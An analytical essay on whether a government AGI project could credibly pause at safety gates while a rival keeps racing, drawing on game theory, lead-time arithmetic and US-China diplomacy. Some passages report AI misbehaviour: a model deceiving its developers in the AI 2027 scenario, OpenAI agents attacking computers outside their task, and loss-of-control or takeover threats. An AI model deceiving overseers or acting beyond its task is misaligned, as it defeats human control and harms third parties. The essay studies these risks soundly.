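# Could a state AGI project credibly halt at a safety gate while a rival presses on?

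## What would it mean for a state AGI project to halt at a safety gate?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies do most of the work towards it, but some officials and researchers have considered what would happen if a government led it. A state AGI project is a government-directed programme to build AGI, whether the government owns the laboratories or contracts with them. Proposals for such projects often include safety gates, which are points, fixed in advance, that the project may not pass until it meets a stated safety condition, such as convincing evidence that its next model will stay under its operators' control.

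A project that cannot meet the gate's condition has to halt. It stops scaling, meaning that it no longer uses more computing power or better methods to train or run a more capable model. During a halt, it can continue safety research and keep using the models it already has.

A rival state may have its own project and no intention of stopping. In that case, the state that halts loses some of its lead, which is the time the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, which stay on the project's machines during a halt. The project can therefore resume scaling where it left off, and a spy who copies the weights has the model without having to train it.

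### One design in detail

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works out what gates might look like in practice. She assumes the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and asks how such a project could reduce its own risks, without taking a position on whether it is likely or wise. Her answers draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

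The project would face four kinds of checkpoint in the life of a model:

1. Before pre-training, the long first phase of training. The plans are final at this point but the run has not begun.
2. After pre-training and before post-training, the phase in which developers fine-tune the model and add safety features.
3. Before internal deployment, when the project's own staff start to use the model, for instance to speed up AI research.
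4. Before any widening of the model's permissions, such as access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a Board with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to go ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the model from nuclear regulation, where reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The Board would set comparable limits for AI, and might tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of other harms.

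The Board would need a supermajority to go ahead or to resume training after a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the Board's size or the fraction required, but she models its appointments on two US nuclear bodies that have at most five members each. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule would require four votes to proceed, so two dissenting members could stop the project from going ahead. A deadlock would also count as a halt.

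The Board would be civilian-led, with technical experts as full members, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. It would rule only on technical safety, and others would decide whether and how to negotiate with a rival after a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the two decisions are not fully separate, since worry about keeping up with adversaries could affect how much risk the members accept, even without their noticing.

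Some dangers will need a response before the next scheduled vote, so any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once through a designated contact. They might then have to justify the decision in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, ultimately from the Board. The President could also order an immediate halt without anyone else's approval, perhaps because of a diplomatic crisis that the engineers know nothing about. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks, so the order would go through a person inside rather than a remote switch. But Hastings-Woodhouse gives the decision to restart to the Board, and a president who wanted to overrule it would presumably have to change the law, replace members or ignore them.

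She expects these gates to halt development. She argues that researchers cannot yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that keeps to that standard anyway should plan on pausing. Nobody knows how long the missing science would take. The state would therefore probably have to stop for an unknown length of time, which is much harder to accept during a race than a short delay for repairs.

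She sketches a plan for that event, called "US pause". It applies when the project has stopped frontier training because of imminent catastrophic risk, the Board finds the concern credible, and no safe way forward is expected for some time. Under the plan, the United States should tell China that it has paused, ideally give it verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities, and start work on a non-proliferation treaty.

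The plan is brief and leaves some of the hardest parts open. The evidence it calls for would show why the United States had stopped, but not that it had stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse does want one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories to run a separate research effort on verification, meaning ways to check that a state is doing what it says. But she intends those tools mainly for a treaty, which comes last in the sequence. A rival that sees evidence of a dangerous capability also learns that the capability can be built. She does not settle what the project should do if China sees the evidence and continues anyway. She lists China getting close to AGI as another crisis to prepare for, but gives no instructions for handling it.

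Centralisation does solve one problem, which is that competing companies have a reason to weaken their own safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a version of Anthropic's safety policy that let the company lower its requirements if a less cautious AI developer was outpacing it. A single project can set one list of thresholds for everybody, with no domestic competitor to gain from ignoring them.

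A state project would still be racing other states, and may well feel that pressure more keenly than a company does. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the United States would most likely start such a project to reach AGI before its adversaries. She warns that when test results are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe. That fear could be mistaken, as several scientists who built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project later came to think theirs had been, with wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress driving much of the project's haste. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the analysts who track Chinese progress separate from the teams that build the models, so that nobody has a motive to exaggerate the threat.

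### Three questions about credibility

A halt is credible if others have reason to expect it beforehand, to believe it when the state announces it, and to expect it to last. A project can do well on one of these and badly on the other two.

Whether the state stops depends mostly on people and institutions inside it: who sits on the board, what the law allows, what the president wants, and how far ahead its leaders think the country is. Most of Hastings-Woodhouse's design concerns this question. Her gates would make stopping easier to order and harder to evade, but they cannot guarantee that leaders who believe a rival is months behind will respect a board's vote to stop.

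The project's internal rules count for much less in convincing a rival that it has halted, because the rival cannot watch the board vote. The rival sees an announcement about a secret project in sealed data centres, made by a government with strong reasons to mislead it. If the rival concludes that the halt is a ruse, it will act as though there had been no halt. Even if it is sure that the leader has stopped, it might use the time to catch up.

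A halt may not last, because the project keeps its weights, chips and staff and could quickly resume scaling. A breakout is a return to scaling, open or secret, by a state that had halted. The temptation to break out grows as the rival closes the gap, and each side has to consider the other's temptation as well as its own. The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 held until testing resumed in 1961. The halts that AI companies ordered in 2026 are a more recent but smaller test of whether a halt can last.

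### Where the two governments stood in late 2026

The idea of a state AGI project entered official American debate through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report, which Hastings-Woodhouse quotes, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy, its national laboratories, universities and large AI companies are to build a shared computing platform for science. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to the text reproduced in Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*. But the Mission is mainly for scientific discovery, and it does not bring AGI development under government control.

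A second body followed on 4 October 2026, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, but an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The Force is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the proper role of the federal government. Clayton said in an interview, quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, that "The risk of not being first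 is high." He did not compare this with the risk of being first with an unsafe system, as he would have to do at a safety gate.

After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led China by at least a year, perhaps two, and gave that as a reason for keeping American AI closed to China. If he believes that estimate, a lead that large would also let the United States halt without immediately falling behind, but he did not draw that conclusion.

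Beijing's language is softer, but its direction is much the same. War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication, notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", with AI at the centre. Xi speaks of guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping the technology under human control, but a government can pursue both aims without slowing its scaling. China has also objected to American technology restrictions since the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, which Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported.

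The White House announced that the September summit had produced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government confirmed both but called them a dialogue and a channel on AI (both texts appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what it would tell the other.

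War on the Rocks classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to make rivals less opaque to each other, and compares it with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The arrangement includes no enforcement or verification and does not restrict development. The channel could carry the message that opens the "US pause" plan, but it would give Beijing no way to check whether the message was true.

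Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue with China, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods could make it easier for the two states to agree on when a safety gate should close, because they would measure danger in the same way.

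Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. The one specific result on AI came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to human control in general and names no limits on military systems. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding.

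Even a firm version of that promise would cover only how armies use AI, so a state could keep it while training larger models every month. Bessent treated military use and model development as separate matters. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the same interview he said American laboratories needed to hold their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

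Trump's remarks that week are harder to interpret. In Shenzhen he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle the technology, as WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reported. A day later, in Washington, he said that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He had refused in September to slow the technology down, so this is a change of tone, and it could lead to gates that both states observe. However, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The two leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

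## When would it make sense to stop while the rival continues?

A state that reaches a safety gate has to choose without knowing for certain what its rival will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two simple models of that choice. In both, two states each decide whether to stop or race, and a number shows how much a state would like each outcome.

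### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does best by racing while its rival stops. Each cell below shows the state's payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State stops | 7, 7 | 0, 10 |
| State races | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing earns the state 10 points instead of 7 if the rival stops, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is better in either case, so no assurance from the rival should change the state's mind. Both states race and end up with 3 points each, although they could have had 7 each if both had stopped.

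A trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, differs only in that each state prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Swapping the 10 and the 7 turns one game into the other.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State stops | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| State races | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, but stopping is now the best reply to one that stops, so the state's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Let q be the probability the state assigns to the rival stopping. The expected payoff from stopping is 10q, because the state gets 10 if the rival stops and nothing if it doesn't. The expected payoff from racing is 7q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 4q. Stopping is better when 10q > 3 + 4q, or q > 0.5, so a state with these preferences should stop only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to stop too.

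In a prisoner's dilemma, diplomats would have to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing racing, whereas in a trust dilemma they would only have to change what each side believes about the other.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of those who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that, on these premises, even winning would be dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for such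 an advantage would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would hold enormous power over their own country. States that put survival first should therefore prefer joint restraint to a race, even one they expect to win.

Katzke and Futerman's example uses payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for stopping alone. (Their table gives the 2 to the state that stops alone, which contradicts their description of the game and looks like a slip.) These payoffs lower the threshold from one half to one ninth, so a state can have reason to stop even if it thinks the rival will probably race. This is why they think checks on a rival could be good enough even if they are far from perfect. But they chose the payoffs to illustrate the game, and nobody has measured how much worse a race would be than restraint.

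Greater danger lowers the threshold, but it doesn't always make stopping the better choice. Suppose racing becomes riskier, so that every outcome in which anybody races loses two points. The threshold in the second table drops from 0.5 to 0.375. But a state that is certain the rival will race still does three points better by racing (1 against −2), because it faces the extra danger whether it stops or not.

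A commitment works by changing the payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman also think no realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to survival. A legally binding gate of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would change the payoffs by adding domestic consequences for racing, but leaders who believed the country's survival was at stake would probably accept those consequences.

### A rival that is certain to continue

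In both tables, racing is the best choice against a rival that is sure to race, because stopping alone is assumed to be the worst outcome for a state. That assumption may be wrong. A state that halts keeps its models and may still finish first. If it finishes second, the result may be tolerable as long as the rival's system is safe.

A slightly richer calculation allows for this. Give a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, the value 0, and the state's own safe win the value 1. A safe win by the rival has the value v, which lies between 0 and 1 for a state that would rather lose than see a catastrophe. Let r be the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, whoever wins, and p the state's chance of finishing first. Each course of action is then worth

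(1 − r)[p + (1 − p)v].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The bracket is the average value of the outcome if catastrophe is avoided, with the state's own win counted in full and the rival's counted at v.

Suppose a state that continues faces a 0.2 risk of catastrophe and has a 0.8 chance of finishing first. Halting to do more safety work cuts the risk to 0.1 but also cuts the chance of finishing first to 0.5. A state with a safer lead might halt for just as long and still have a 0.7 chance of finishing first.

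| Course | r | p | Value if v = 0.4 | Value if v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.704 | 0.768 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Stop with a safer lead | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.738 | 0.846 |

If a state values a safe win by its rival (v) at 0.4, it should continue when its lead is thin, because continuing is worth 0.704 and stopping 0.63. With a safer lead, it should stop, because stopping is then worth 0.738. If v is 0.8, it should stop even with the thin lead, by 0.81 to 0.768. With the thin lead, stopping is better once v exceeds about 0.66. With the safer lead, that threshold falls to about 0.09, so almost any state that sees some value in a safe rival win should stop.

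All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true risks. The halving of r is the most doubtful, because it assumes that the halt makes the whole race safer even though the rival continues. If the rival is reckless, r may be no lower than before. The first factor is then the same whether the state halts or continues, and continuing is better for any v below 1. A halt makes the state's own system safer, but it also makes the rival's system more likely to come first. If the rival's system has a 0.3 chance of ending in catastrophe and finishes first half the time, it alone adds 0.15 to the overall risk. In that case r would stay above 0.1 even if the halting state made its own system perfectly safe.

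A halting state could reduce the risk it faces if it loses the race by giving its safety research to the rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, favour joint work on safety partly because it would make whoever finishes first more likely to know how to control the system. Sharing might also give away some of the state's lead, since it would be hard to explain why a model is unsafe without revealing something about how it works.

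### How bad would it be to lose?

Much of the disagreement about halting is over v, the value a state places on a rival's safe success, where 0 is as bad as losing control and 1 is as good as its own safe success. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States on the verge of superintelligence that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. They say a state that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, even though it would be risking everybody's. Their example treats a Chinese victory as being as bad as a loss of control, so it sets v at 0. If a Chinese system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, and if holding back were as good as a safe American success whenever China didn't build superintelligence, holding back would be the better choice for v above about 0.56.

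People have held very different views on this point. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test burning up the atmosphere. By contrast, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies that v is below zero. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who reason this way could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

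One argument for a low v is that an authoritarian winner would fix its values permanently. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "race-to-safe-first" thesis and objects that being first gives no lasting control over others, who can copy a model and strip out its safeguards. If he is right, the leader gains less by winning than it thinks.

The case for halting alone also depends on whether superintelligence would cancel out nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A state that kept its deterrent could come second and remain independent, so its v would be fairly high. It would also gain less by coming first, because the rival would keep a deterrent too. The case for halting alone is therefore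 strongest if superintelligence is dangerous but not militarily decisive. Katzke and Futerman assume that it is decisive, which makes joint restraint look better and stopping alone look worse.

### Models of the race

The calculation above treats the risks as given. Three formal models offer possible explanations for those risks, based on how competitors behave when caution slows them down.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, which it assumes will be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team can improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, extra teams and extra enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. A state AGI project would replace several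 companies with one team, which could reduce the danger, but it might also be more hostile to its foreign competitor than the companies were, which could increase it.

"Racing to the Precipice" found that, surprisingly, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows a competitor is just ahead has a strong reason to drop its precautions, whereas one that is unsure may keep some of them. But a state deciding whether to halt also wants to know whether its rival is racing at all, and in a trust dilemma, knowing this can make both sides safer.

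Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks, which also fall on other states. If the leader and the laggard (the state that is behind) are only moderately hostile to each other, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard in a bitterly hostile contest does not hold back in this way.

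The case where the rival is behind is fairly encouraging for a leader at a safety gate, because the rival may hold off from deploying. But a long halt lets the rival catch up, and the model then no longer predicts that it will hold off. A leader that stopped alone would have to finish its safety work, or get the rival to halt too, before the rival caught up.

The bleakest result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are racing to deploy AGI, which is worth V to whoever succeeds. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. Its system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. In the simplest version, a safe system gives the leader all of V and the follower nothing, while an unsafe one costs each of them D. The two expected payoffs are:

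- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only when the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V > [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A state there deploys even though it expects a loss, because it would lose more by letting the rival deploy. Suppose, again for illustration, that I = 8, π = 0.8 and D = 200. The thresholds are then 10 and 60. If AGI is worth 40, the leader can expect −16 and the follower −40, so both would rush to deploy. Doubling D moves the upper threshold to 110 and leaves the lower one at 10. A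 worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which racing is self-destructive without slowing the race.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back from attacking can expect to survive, and has more reason to hold back the more destructive the war would be. In the AGI race he describes, holding back protects nobody, because the rival's failure would be just as deadly as the state's own.

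The result depends on the assumption that the chance of catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys. This is the reckless-rival case from the formula above, in which halting does not change r. The comparison also omits the possibility that neither state deploys. Tan defends this by saying that he is modelling a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts his model with one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, a policy research institute. They examine the choice before a race begins and find that joint restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of moving first.

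A project at a safety gate would be somewhere between these two situations. It would already be racing, but a gate before a training run comes well before either side could deploy AGI. Tan accepts that a leader confident that its rival could not deploy for a long time could go back to weighing pros and cons in the ordinary way. His grim conclusion applies mainly to the end of a close race, so the early gates in Hastings-Woodhouse's design should be easier to honour than the last ones.

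In a variation on the model, each state believes that its own system is safer than the rival's. The catastrophe term then no longer cancels out, and it gives each state a reason to go faster. A state that puts its own chance of a safe system at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.7, with the other numbers as before, would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, just to stop the rival from going first. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". It could be a strong argument against halting, since most governments presumably think they are more careful than their adversaries.

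But a state that has just failed its own safety test has less reason than usual to think its system is safer than the rival's. If it now puts its own chance of safety at 0.7 and the rival's at 0.8, the premium becomes a penalty, and the state should prefer to follow unless AGI is worth more than 40. The rival has probably not solved the problem either, though, and if both systems are equally unsafe, the term cancels out again.

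The model also applies to the "US pause" plan, in which Washington would show Beijing evidence of the danger. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because a higher estimate of D does not affect the decision to deploy first. Evidence about π could matter more. If China learned that its next system had only a 0.2 chance of being safe, its lower threshold would rise from 10 to 40, because a system that is likely to fail is unlikely to bring the prize. Washington would therefore do better to show China that its methods are likely to fail than to describe how bad the failure would be.

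Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. In the first, a developer would post a bond that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. His model requires a bond of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and he concedes that no company or state could post that much. In the second, the winner would share its gains with the loser. In the example above, the loser's share would have to be about 45% to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together. A believable promise to share would also raise v, so a state would lose less by stopping first. Tan doesn't explain what would make the winner keep its promise.

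### What if a state wants supremacy?

The case for a trust dilemma assumes that states want security. Offensive realists in international relations hold that great powers seek dominance because no lesser position is safe without a world government. Some leaders may also want dominance for its own sake. If supremacy adds four points to the payoff for racing alone, that payoff rises from 7 to 11, above the 10 for joint restraint. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma again, and the state should race even if it is certain that the rival will stop. There is some evidence that the United States seeks dominance. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has declared that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share its makers' goals.

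The main reply is that a state can enjoy supremacy only if it survives and keeps control of the system that won it. An additional one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would lower the payoff from 11 to 9.9, making joint restraint the better outcome again. But a government that wanted supremacy badly enough, or thought the risk small enough, would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman would add that gaining supremacy over other countries could destroy a state's own political system, by giving a few people more power than the rest of the state combined. This should worry legislators, judges and generals, but it might not worry a president who expected to be one of those few people.

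It is also unclear whether both states want supremacy through AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because its public statements and behaviour don't clearly suggest that it is. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which would be odd for a government in an all-out race. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a secret programme would leave few public traces and a government might sell chips for the money.

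They warn, however, that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe a race is on. In a trust dilemma, Beijing would judge the chance of an American halt partly by what American leaders had said beforehand. Years of talk about dominance could keep its estimate too low to justify stopping, and China would then continue even if both governments preferred to stop.

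## How long a halt could a lead pay for?

A state with a large enough lead might halt without waiting for its rival to do the same. In the worked example above, a more secure lead made stopping the better choice even for a state that saw little good in losing to its rival. Several writers treat the lead as time the leader can use for safety work before the most dangerous steps.

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to end up running the effort to build AGI, and argued that a healthy lead over China would let it give up some time to get safety right. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, the leading American company slows down after finding signs that its newest model is deceiving it. A Chinese project that stole an earlier model's weights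 is only months behind, so the US government gives the company its domestic competitors' computing power to keep it in front.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts four plans by how much political will they need. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for that work. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little computing power. A state AGI project that took its safety gates seriously would be attempting something like Plan B, so it would want a lead of at least a year.

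### Amodei's limit

The most prominent recent version is in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He says that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers unrelated to their task. He worries that in six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

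Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He doesn't think a slowdown would have helped in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. His plan has three steps: companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He says pacing does not mean halting training.

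China sets the limit on how far he would go. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* If they slow by more than that, he fears, the Chinese projects could pull ahead and put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily. He would protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and better security against theft. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks that widening it over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits with Beijing. (Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back.)

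In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. These two commitments would conflict if a safety problem took longer to solve than the lead lasted, and a state project has to plan for that situation.

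### The arithmetic

Published estimates usually give a lead as the number of months since the leader was where the rival is now. Call this number L, and suppose the rival advances at s times the leader's former pace. If the leader halts for T months, the rival makes up sT months of ground, and the remaining lead is

L − sT.

If the leader has a six-month lead (L) and the rival moves at 0.8 times the leader's former pace (s), a three-month halt cuts the lead to 3.6 months. A halt of L/s, or 7.5 months, eliminates the lead, because the rival needs that long to reach the leader's present capability.

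A leader would probably want to keep some of its lead. To restart two months ahead, it could halt for five months, because (6 − 2)/0.8 = 5. It could also slow down instead of stopping. At half its former speed it would lose only 0.3 months of lead each month, so the six-month lead would last 20 months. But its models would gain ten months' worth of capability in that time, which a project that has just failed a safety test is supposed to prevent.

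T counts only time in which the leader makes no progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives his group's estimates for weaker measures. If a company delayed one large training run by six weeks but continued its other research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If a rule kept every improved model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days, full automation of that research would come about two months later. A state project that stopped its training runs but let its researchers keep improving their methods would therefore gain very little time, though it would also lose very little of its lead.

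### What could use up the lead faster

The formula assumes that the rival moves at a steady pace and gets no sudden help. The table shows what happens to the same six-month lead when that assumption fails.

| During the halt | Lead left after 3 months | Lead gone after |
|---|---|---|
| The rival moves at 0.8 of the leader's former pace | 3.6 months | 7.5 months |
| The rival matches the leader's former pace | 3 months | 6 months |
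| The rival's pace doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 after 3 months | 3.6 months | 5.25 months |
| The rival steals the newest weights after 1 month | none | 1 month |

Theft does the most damage to a lead, and a halt makes it worse, because a leader that has stopped scaling will not soon have a better model than the one that was stolen. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing weights, copying secret methods or training on the outputs of American models. Citing RAND, Parrack warns that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that they may be unable to do so without government help. A state project would have that help. It could also use the halt to improve its security, but doing that work before the halt would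 be safer.

Distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the leader's outputs, is a slower way to lose a lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, although there is little evidence for that figure. The article suggests that the total benefit of following the United States is probably a little larger, because Chinese companies can also read about American methods, steal secrets and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

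American companies have begun to hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find workarounds. The protection is weaker for coding, because developers can still see the code a model writes and most of the actions it takes.

Copying helps a rival reach the leader's level but not pass it. A rival that depends on copying could close in on a halted leader quickly and then slow down, because it would have nothing new to copy. ChinaTalk similarly argues that if companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. If a state project released nothing, its rival would have to rely on espionage or its own research.

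AI could also speed up the rival's research, as in the third row of the table. Chinese companies seem to be closest to American ones in coding, according to ChinaTalk, and most AI research is software work. They could therefore be less far behind in coding, the skill that would help them catch up, than they are overall.

### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models now score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months ago. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months, and Amodei says it is rarely more than six to 12, as Freedom Bunker reported in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).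 Trump's estimate of at least a year, and perhaps two, is well above most of these.

Epoch dates a model by its public release, which probably makes the lead look smaller than it is. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas there is some evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out, so the ChinaTalk article adds two months to the lead. But comparing released models could not detect a secret Chinese programme, which is what an American president deciding whether to halt would worry about most.

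Another common comparison measures how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, are behind the best closed ones. This gap can be mistaken for the one between the United States and China, because most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. But an open American model narrows it without moving China forward by the same amount, since China may already have something as good, and a Chinese model that stays secret doesn't affect it at all. A state project would almost certainly keep its weights secret, so neither side could judge the other's progress from open models.

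These estimates will soon be tested by how long China takes to match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI predicted that China would do so before the end of that year, while the think tank IAPS expected it in February 2027.

### How much time would the safety work need?

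A lead of about seven months fits Greenblatt's Plan C, the plan for a company acting on its own, but is shorter than the one to three years in Plan B. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 or 14 months if China could not follow American work so closely. That would just reach the low end of Plan B, but only if the United States could stop nearly all the copying.

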